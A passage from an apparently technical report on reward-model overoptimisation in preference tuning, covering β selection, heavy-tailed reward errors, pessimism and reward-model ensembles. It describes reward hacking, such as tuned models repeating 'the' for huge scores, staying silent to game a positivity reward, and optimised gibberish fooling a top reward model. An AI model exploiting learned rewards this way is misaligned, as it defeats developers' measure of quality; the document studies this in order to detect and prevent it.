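The developer can also test the formula on the same responses by reweighting them, as Ziegler and colleagues did to estimate the best possible tune. For many values of β, the developer averages the true rewards with weights proportional to exp(r̂/β) to find where the true reward of a perfectly executed tune would peak. A pool of 8,192 responses can represent a KL divergence of at most 9 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable well below that limit, once a few responses have most of the weight.

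*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating where the true reward peaks. The method converts the learned rewards to percentiles, collects true-reward scores once for a sample of responses, and solves for the n or β at which the slope of the mean true reward is zero. In tests with reward models fitted to 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, it found the peak where there was one. Where the learned reward disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was the reference model.

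Their theorem states that the mean true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows, but this doesn't hold for every bounded true reward, as the theorem claims. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of learned reward and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. The mean true reward then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to 0.01 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 10,000. The mean true reward does have a single peak if the average true reward rises and then falls with the percentile of learned reward. A developer should check this by sweeping a wide range of n before relying on the calculation.

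### Choosing β or a stopping point

The following procedure needs a measure of quality that is separate from the learned reward, such as new human judgements or a stronger AI judge that people have checked. The model that supplied the training labels does not qualify.

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts that do not appear in the comparison data. Draw a large pool of responses to each from the reference model and score them with the learned reward.
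2. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, find the best-of-n response to each prompt and have the yardstick compare it with an ordinary response from the reference model. Do the same with responses drawn from the pool in proportion to exp(r̂/β), for several values of β.
3. Find where the win rate peaks in each sweep. If several settings are too close to separate, take the one with the least divergence.
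4. Start the tune with the β at which the second sweep peaked, and note the mean learned reward there.
5. Save checkpoints and have responses from each one judged, most often as the mean learned reward approaches the noted value. Keep the checkpoint with the best judgements, even if the learned reward was still rising.

If the yardstick is a model that can score every response, step 2 needs no repeated sampling for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used an estimator from Nakano and colleagues, which sorts the S responses to a prompt from highest to lowest learned reward. The chance that the response in position k is the best of n responses drawn at random from the pool is C(S − k, n − 1)/C(S, n), where C counts combinations. Weighting the true rewards by these chances and adding them up gives the average true reward of best-of-n for any n up to S.

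Human judgements are noisier. With 1,000 judgements per setting, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the developer won't be able to find the exact position of a flat peak. The developer can learn almost nothing from a single prompt. One example from Gao and colleagues was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. The best of 10 responses answered "a sponge". The best of 100 answered "a tornado", which had a higher learned reward but a much lower gold reward. The gold reward recovered with the best of 30,000, which gave an answer about potholes.

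If the win rate falls from the start of the sweep, the learned reward is not ready to use, and the developer needs more or better comparisons before choosing any β. If the win rate is still rising at the largest n, the reward model can support at least that much selection. However, a long tune can go further than any practical n and may run into errors the sweep didn't reveal. These errors are especially dangerous if they have heavy tails, meaning that a few very rare responses have enormously inflated scores.

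The sweep is also a better way to choose between reward models than comparing their accuracy on a test set. Raychev and colleagues saved a reward model at several points in its training and used each version to tune a model. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better model than a later one with 82.3%.

The clearest sign that a tune has gone too far is that the learned reward keeps rising while the independent judgements level off or fall. The developer can often notice other signs sooner by reading the responses, which may get longer without adding information or begin to share openings and phrases across unrelated prompts. The learned reward may also become worse at predicting the judges' choices. When any of these signs appears, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or raise β, and collect comparisons on the responses that showed the problem.

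A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons and refits the reward can expect the best budget to grow by one or two nats of efficient divergence, and should repeat the sweep to measure the change. Switching to a new reward model, judge or reference model can shift the best budget by much more.

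## Reward errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A best-of-n sweep cannot reveal reward errors on responses too rare to appear in it, so developers rely on the KL penalty to keep those responses rare. If tuning makes a response with reference probability p common, the KL divergence from the reference model rises by roughly log(1/p) nats. The penalty keeps such responses rare only if their reward errors grow more slowly than log(1/p) as p falls.

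### Light and heavy tails

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r* + δ. The upper tail of the error is P(δ > t), the probability that a response from the reference model is overrated by more than t. The tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) · P(δ > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. It is light if it eventually stays below some decaying exponential. Normally distributed errors and errors with an upper limit are light-tailed, while lognormal and power-law errors are heavy-tailed.

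If the learned reward has a heavy upper tail, Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)] is infinite however large β is. The formula for the best tuned model then doesn't apply, because for any model, another has a higher objective.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a tuned model can reach an arbitrarily high mean learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its mean, so these models are little or no better than the reference model.

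### A large score for almost no divergence

Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and P(δ > t) = t^(−2) under the reference model. Errors above 10,000 then have probability 10^(−8). A tuned model raises this to 0.001 and leaves everything else in proportion. Its mean learned reward rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Its divergence from the reference model is

0.001 · log(0.001/10^(−8)) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

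Only a thousandth of the probability has moved, so the mean true reward changes by at most 0.001. Choosing a higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper:

| errors above | reference probability | tuned probability | KL divergence (nats) | learned reward gained | most that normal errors of unit spread allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^(−8) | 10^(−3) | 0.0105 | at least 10 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−12) | 10^(−5) | 0.00015 | at least 10 | 0.017 |
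| 100,000,000 | 10^(−16) | 10^(−5) | 0.00024 | at least 1,000 | 0.022 |

The last column is √(2K), the limit for normally distributed rewards. The KL penalty for favouring a response depends on the logarithm of its reference probability, and the gain in reward depends on the size of the error. When errors follow a power law, they grow far faster than the logarithm, so the developer cannot fix the problem with a smaller KL budget or a larger β.

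### Independent light-tailed errors

The opposite case is surprisingly favourable. The tuned model is π* reweighted by exp(δ/β). If δ is independent of r* under the reference model, this factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it does not change the distribution of true reward. The mean true reward therefore equals the value that the known-reward formula gives at the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that this mean grows without limit as β falls if the true reward has no upper limit.

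Part of the divergence still comes from selecting for error rather than true reward. If the true reward and the error are normal with equal variances, half of the divergence comes from selecting for error, and the tune achieves 71% of the gain in true reward possible at the same divergence.

The theorem holds at every β only if the error's tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do. This condition is slightly stronger than light tails. For example, an error with P(δ > t) = e^(−t) is light-tailed, but Z is infinite when β is 1 or less.

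Kwa and colleagues also show that the contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors does not depend on KL divergence. They consider selecting only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough compared with the true reward, the mean true reward of the selected responses falls back to the reference model's, because a very high score nearly always results from one extreme error. The mean true reward grows without limit when the errors have sufficiently light tails.

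In best-of-n simulations with n up to 65,536, the error had half the spread of the true reward in all but one case. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising as n increased. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually began to fall when n reached around 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has too heavy a tail to have a finite mean, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

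### Light tails do not prevent overoptimisation

The weak point of the favourable result is its assumption that the reward error is independent of the true reward. In the running example every reward is bounded, so the tails are as light as possible, but the large error is on the bad response c, which has a low true reward. Tuning on the learned rewards of 0, 1 and 4 therefore still produces a model that mostly gives c.

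Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, a weaker condition than independence. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. High scores come almost entirely from responses in this range, because only those have errors. The limit of the mean true reward is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because within this range a higher true reward still makes a high score more likely. With either value, the gain in true reward is bounded.

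They suggest that dependence of this kind explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, although they also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. A developer who finds light-tailed errors has ruled out the extreme failure in the table, but still needs independent judgements to detect the ordinary failure.

### Whether training finds the extreme responses

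The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad models with high scores exist near the reference model, but not that training reaches them. A run that samples two million responses has a 2% chance of including a response with probability 10^(−8), and training cannot reinforce a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues add that with a penalty instead of a cap, the learned reward and the divergence may both grow without limit, and the true reward may grow with them.

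They expect a worse result under a cap on divergence. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the mean score but also increase divergence. To offset that increase, the model can lower the quality of its ordinary responses instead of exploiting the reward less often, and it loses little of the score by doing so once the score is very large. This argument is informal and assumes that training can find ever more extreme exploits.

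Training can find responses with very large reward errors if the error increases step by step. Kwa and colleagues tuned Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on a reward to which they had deliberately added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable, with somewhat more uses of "the" than usual. Later, the responses contained "the" a very large number of times, and the learned reward passed one billion. Each extra "the" raised the score, so training did not have to find these responses by luck. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

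### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

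Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the study also included a search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored about 2.6 above the average for Llama's responses, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 in learned reward. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the mean by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

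These results are reassuring, but they cover only two reward models from 2023, and the 2024 search method used to test them may have missed high-reward sequences. A light-tailed learned reward suggests, but does not prove, that its errors are light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in principle cancel.

Newer reward models can give far more extreme scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The model gave GPT-5's reference answers an average score of 17.5, but two kinds of optimised gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so a test on them would not have revealed the problem.

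The search used no KL penalty, and the paper does not report how probable the gibberish is under a reference model, so the result does not measure the tail. By the known-reward formula, a score advantage of 26 over a good answer can offset a reference probability lower by a factor of e^(26/β), which is e^(260) at β = 0.1 and e^(2600) at β = 0.01. Long gibberish may well be too improbable under the reference model to matter at β = 0.1 but probable enough to matter at β = 0.01.

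Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a setting closer to an ordinary tune. They found that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a model to exploit the same Skywork reward model under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A second reward model's score for the same outputs first rose and then fell. These scores came from the model being trained, whereas the theorem concerns scores under the reference model. The experiment shows that a tune can reach extreme scores that do not appear in the reference model's own samples.

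*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense from this report. It rescales learned rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Rewards bounded in this way are never heavy-tailed in the sense used here. The paper estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and found everything from light to heavy in its own sense. These estimates show that the distribution of scores varies a lot between prompts, so a developer should check prompts individually instead of pooling all the scores.

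### Bounding the reward or the probability ratio

A limit on the learned reward removes the heavy-tail effect. If all scores lie in a range of width R, a divergence of K nats raises their mean by at most R · √(K/2). With R = 1, the 0.0105 nats from the table can raise the mean by at most about 0.07.

The clipping range has to be reasonably tight. In the running example, clipping scores at 1 lowers c's learned reward from 4 to 1. The tuned model at β = 1 then gives the good response b with probability 0.628, compared with 0.635 under the true reward and 0.481 without clipping. Clipping at 10 would change nothing. Clipping also discards real differences beyond the limits. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is itself heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to take the size of very large gains or losses into account.

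The alternative is to penalise large probability ratios more severely. Zhang, Li and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E_π[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient and is closely related to the chi-squared regularisation that the next section covers. The first tuned model in the table multiplies some probabilities by 100,000. Its KL divergence is only 0.0105 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats.

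They prove that a cap on this divergence limits the mean learned reward when the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. Such tails can be heavy, but the theorem does not cover the power law in the table. They also prove a limit for best-of-n, which can increase a response's probability by at most a factor of n.

An experiment comparing KL and Rényi penalties raised the magnitude of each learned reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the responses, so best-of-n would choose the same ones, but greatly widens the gaps at the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. All the runs used a coefficient of 1, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence,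 so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall rather than from its different shape.

### How much information a safe reward needs

The results so far concern how errors are distributed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information about the true reward a learned reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

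The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function unrelated to the true one. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper assumes that the second baseline is far below the first, and calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between them.

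Let v be that threshold, and let u be the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there. To reach v, the learned reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p_att) · [ v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome depends on its environment. We average this probability over the environments the agent might face, and p_att is the largest such average across outcomes. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits, so if p_att is one in a million, the learned reward needs about 4 million bits. A pairwise verdict carries at most one bit, and only about 0.16 bits if κ = 1 and the rewards differ by 1.

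The factor 1/p_att arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. In the simplest version of the proof, outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The learned reward has to rank a safe outcome first in every group, which takes 4 bits per group.

Preference tuning fits this pattern if we treat the prompt as the environment, since a response to a prompt is available only when that prompt arrives. With a million equally likely prompts, the bound requires about 4 bits per prompt. The requirement is this high because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, whereas real reward models work only because they generalise.

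Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to outcomes grouped into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward. They argue that the number of bits required stays huge if all outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. But a broad cell, such as "the power grid keeps running", may contain an outcome attainable in almost every environment, in which case p_att is close to 1 and only a few bits are required. Their estimate that a safe coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes is an illustration of the formula, not a measurement. Reward models also start from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which may supply far more information about preferences than the comparisons do.

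Another assumption is that the designer fixes the learned reward before the agent learns about its environment. The reward therefore cannot reflect evidence in the environment about what people want, such as the fact that ordinary behaviour there causes no harm. An agent that maximised a correct posterior mean based on all the evidence would do at least as well on average as the first baseline. This supports one of the paper's remedies, which is to keep updating the reward with new feedback and with evidence from the environment.

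### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also claim that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They model the limit as a KL penalty towards the best uninformed policies, with 1/β as the optimisation pressure. Their theorem is that, for any positive number of bits, there is a learned reward containing at most that many bits, and a value of β, with which the agent does better than the first baseline. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes truly better than others.

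The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it does not show that a reward fitted to comparisons will work, how to find β, or how large the improvement is. It is consistent with the earlier result that a gentle tune helps when the learned and true rewards have positive covariance.

### A reference model that only imitates safe behaviour

A KL penalty also relies on it being safe to stay close to the reference model. Reference models learn by imitating text that people wrote. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates.

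Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it probability 0.01. Imitation training minimises the divergence of the demonstrators from the reference model, which here is only 0.01 nats. A tuned model that takes the action half the time is 1.6 nats from the reference model, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

More training data may not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the demonstrators, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the learned reward. Both programs fit the data equally well. If the second is 30 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−30) of the first one's weight, so a tuned model can switch to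 reward-seeking behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats, however long it continues. More data rules out only the programs whose triggering event has already occurred, and simple new events keep occurring.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without preference tuning. The tuned model played a teacher, and its reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive a simulated student's replies were. When its KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence once the pattern had begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the tuned model stayed silent only some of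 the time. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the tuned model's conversations were rated better than Mixtral's 11% of the time at 20 nats and 15% at 10 nats.

The reward here was bounded, so heavy tails did not contribute to the result. Repetition let the model produce an undesirable response with much less KL divergence than its length would suggest, and the same could be true of repetitive gibberish. Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget did not make the silences less frequent, and at 20 nats it made them more frequent. A low divergence per token is therefore not reassuring, and developers should track the total for each response or conversation. The summarisation tunes that Song and colleagues measured ended 27 to 69 nats from their reference models, above both budgets.

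The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator. The silent strategy was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. Finally, the positivity of a student's replies is a much cruder reward than one fitted to comparisons of the teacher's answers. Judges making those comparisons would probably have rejected silence.

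Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remaining probability goes to requesting help from a person. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any tuned model within K nats of the cautious model is then also within K nats of the demonstrators.

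Nobody knows how to compute such a model at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same explanation. The method also needs people available to answer requests for help, and staying close to human behaviour may prevent the tuned model from performing much better than humans.

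## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Nobody can yet build the cautious reference model that Cohen and colleagues propose, but a developer can instead use pessimism, which means lowering the scores, before the tune, of responses whose reward is uncertain.

Lowering the reward where it is uncertain requires a measure of how unreliable each score is. In this section, we therefore give the reward of each response a probability distribution p, with mean r̂ and variance σ². The formula for the best tuned model uses only one number per response, so the developer has to choose a single score to represent the distribution.

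### Three scores for one uncertain reward

By the earlier result on posterior means, a developer who trusts the distribution and wants the highest expected reward should use its mean, with no further correction. In the running example, suppose c's fitted score of 4 has an error variance of 4, and the developer knows that true rewards under the reference model have mean 0.39 and variance 0.24. If both distributions are roughly normal, the posterior mean for c is 0.59, and a tune at β = 0.5 gives the good response b with probability 0.820. But fitted scores are rarely posterior means, and if the developer takes 4 as the mean, the probability of b is 0.087.

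*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two other scores. The first treats the reward as evidence that a response is optimal. If the reward were known to be r, the probability of being optimal would be exp(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that none is above zero. When r is uncertain, the probability is the average of exp(r/β) over p. Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, then gives a tuned model proportional to π_ref · E_p[exp(r/β)]. The ordinary formula gives the same model if the score is

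β · log E_p[exp(r/β)] = r̂ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution

Uncertainty about r raises this score because the exponential rises more when r increases than it falls when r decreases by the same amount. If r is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 1.54, but a reward known to be 0 gives 1.

The second derivation imagines an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays β for each nat of divergence from p. The score is what remains after the adversary's best move:

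min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) } = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is the tuning problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary's best choice is proportional to p · exp(−r/β). For a normal distribution, the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β and incurs a penalty of σ²/(2β), which leaves a score of r̂ − σ²/(2β).

The signs differ because the developer in the first derivation believes p and wants to know which responses might be optimal, so a chance of excellence counts in a response's favour. In the second derivation, the developer suspects that p overstates the reward and asks how low the reward could be under similar distributions. Overoptimisation comes from scores that are too high, so the second derivation is the one that supports pessimism. Under either rule, a variance that is equal for all responses to a prompt has no effect, because it shifts every score by the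 same amount.

### The running example with a correction

We assume that c's score has mean 4 and variance 4, and that the scores of a and b are exact. The standard deviation of c's score is therefore 2, somewhat more than the 1.5 we found earlier with 100 pairs from the reference model. The table shows the mean true reward under each rule.

| β | no correction | adding σ²/(2β) | subtracting σ²/(2β) | subtracting with σ² wrongly put at 1 | true reward known |
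|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.186 | 0.611 | 0.532 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.825 | 0.383 | 0.825 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.973 | 0.412 | 0.972 |

At β = 1 the penalty lowers c's score from 4 to 2, and the mean true reward is 0.611. At β = 0.5 the penalty doubles, so c's score falls to its true value of 0 and the tune does as well as it would if the reward were known. A smaller β again raises the mean true reward, as it does when the reward is known.

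The result depends on the estimated variance. If the developer estimates it at 1, c still scores 3 at β = 0.5, and the mean true reward is 0.383, below the reference model's 0.390. The partial recovery at β = 0.25 is not evidence that the variance estimate is good. The exponent in the formula is r̂/β − σ²/(2β²), so the variance term eventually outweighs the mean term as β falls. At a low enough β, the rule favours the responses with the least uncertain scores, even if their rewards are poor.

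Pessimism also loses true reward when the high score is right. If c's true reward were 4, the uncorrected tune at β = 0.5 would reach a mean true reward of 3.67 and the corrected one only 0.84.

### Whether the adversary should pay the same β

These formulas penalise both the tuned model and the adversary at a rate of β per nat, but the two rates need not be equal. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets them equal for simplicity and notes that a developer could use a multiple of β for the adversary instead. If β stays at 0.5 in the running example and the adversary's rate rises to 1, the penalty on c halves and the mean true reward falls from 0.825 to 0.715.

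One argument for tying the penalty's weight to β is that the penalty then scales with the reward. If a new reward model doubles every score, the variance quadruples. A developer who doubles β to compensate also doubles the penalty σ²/(2β), so the tuned model is unchanged. With a fixed weight λ, the penalty λσ² would quadruple and become too strong.

β and the weight on the variance serve different purposes. The developer might choose a low β because the reference model needs to change a lot, which is no reason to trust the reward distribution less. At β = 0.01 the tied rule multiplies the variance by 50, so even a small error in the variance has a large effect. It seems safer to start from the tied value and adjust the weight using independent judgements of the tuned model's responses.

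### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in random starting weights, data or both. When they disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

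All three follow from the adversary's formula. With k members, each equally likely to be right, the score is

−β · log[ (1/k) · Σ_i exp(−r_i/β) ]

When β is large, the adversary can barely change the weights on the members, so the score is close to their mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the member with the lowest reward, and the score approaches that reward. Keeping only the first two terms of the score's expansion in 1/β gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This approximation is exact for a normal distribution.

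Suppose eight of ten members give response c a score of 5 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 4 and the variance is 4, as before.

| β | mean | adversary's exact score | mean minus σ²/(2β) | lowest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.78 | 3.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.40 | −4.00 | 0 |

At β = 0.25 the variance penalty gives c a score of −4, although no ensemble member scores it below 0. The exact score is never below the lowest member's score, so it is more sensible for a lopsided ensemble like this one. But the exact score depends heavily on a few low scores when β is small, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles.

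Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few members. With five normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is 71% of the true variance. A true variance of 4 would be estimated at 1 or less about 9% of the time. In the running example, an estimate that low is enough to make a tune at β = 0.5 worse than no tune.

Comparisons cannot determine the constant added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, so each member of the ensemble can have a different one. If one member's constant is very low, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which centres every member's scores near zero.

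### Estimating the variance

Training several complete reward models is the most direct way to estimate uncertainty, but it multiplies the memory and computation needed. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its main argument for estimates that need less of both. Developers can share one language model among the reward models and give each its own small output network or low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the shared ones. They can also use Monte Carlo dropout, which scores a response several times with different parts of the network switched off at random.

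A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The reward is a weighted sum of the network's features z, and the weights have a normal prior. After fitting, the approximate variance of a response's reward is

σ² = zᵀ H⁻¹ z, with H = prior precision + Σ w · (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, z_w and z_l are the features of the winner and loser, and w is larger when the predicted choice is close to 50–50. Each comparison makes the reward more certain along the direction in which its two responses differ. The variance stays high for a response whose features point in a direction that few comparisons have tested. The distribution is normal by construction, so the formula r̂ − σ²/(2β) applies without further approximation. The method's weakness is that it takes the features as given. If the network represents gibberish and good prose by similar features, the variance will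 be low for both.

Quantile models predict several points of the reward distribution, such as its 10th percentile, and the developer can tune on a low one. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, and it is safer when errors have heavy tails, because the variance may then be infinite. But the spread these models learn often reflects disagreement between judges, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work. Tuning on a low percentile then protects people who dislike a response, which is a different aim from guarding against a wrong estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates quantile estimates on held-out data and gives unreliable scores less weight in each training step. The calibrated estimates identified reliable predictions better than existing methods did on three datasets, but the paper leaves broader testing in actual tunes to future work.

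*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to output a confidence as well as a score. A penalty keeps its predicted win rate from becoming too certain. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 1, the best predicted win rate after seeing a response win is ⅔, instead of the 100% that an unpenalised fit approaches. The reward gap is then log 2, or 0.69.

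Comparisons have not shown any of these methods to be clearly best. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested output-network ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer, training each on three preference datasets. Its main score was higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the output-network ensemble on one dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, whereas most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models.

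*RewardUQ* measured the calibration of the estimates on a standard benchmark but did not use any of them in a tune. Good calibration on the benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on the responses that a tune makes common. A variance estimate, like the reward it is supposed to correct, can be unreliable on responses that the training data covers poorly.

### What ensembles achieved in tuning

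Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment. They tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Each ensemble had five members. They flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate human disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. A variance weight of 0.5 worked best, though many other values worked well.

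In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. Stopping it with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2 and resulted in a much lower gold reward. This comparison is the strongest evidence that pessimism lets a developer use a smaller β.

All five members had learned from the same comparisons, including the flipped labels. They differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data, so their disagreement was at best an indirect measure of how much the reward would change with new comparisons.

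Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of the variety matters. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, then fitted five reward models from each version. On held-out comparisons, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run picked the same response more often, and were also more likely to overrate the same responses.

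Ensembles built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, with the largest reward models and a still larger one as the judge, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and an average of 85.3% for individual reward models. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results under noisy labels.

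In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was least common with ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs. A second judge, not trained on the same comparisons, detected more overoptimisation than the first. A developer who evaluates an ensemble with another reward model fitted to the same data will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works.

### Errors that every member shares

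Disagreement reveals only errors that the members don't share. If all ten members in the running example scored c at 4, the variance would be zero, no rule would lower the score, and a tune at β = 0.5 would still end at 0.087.

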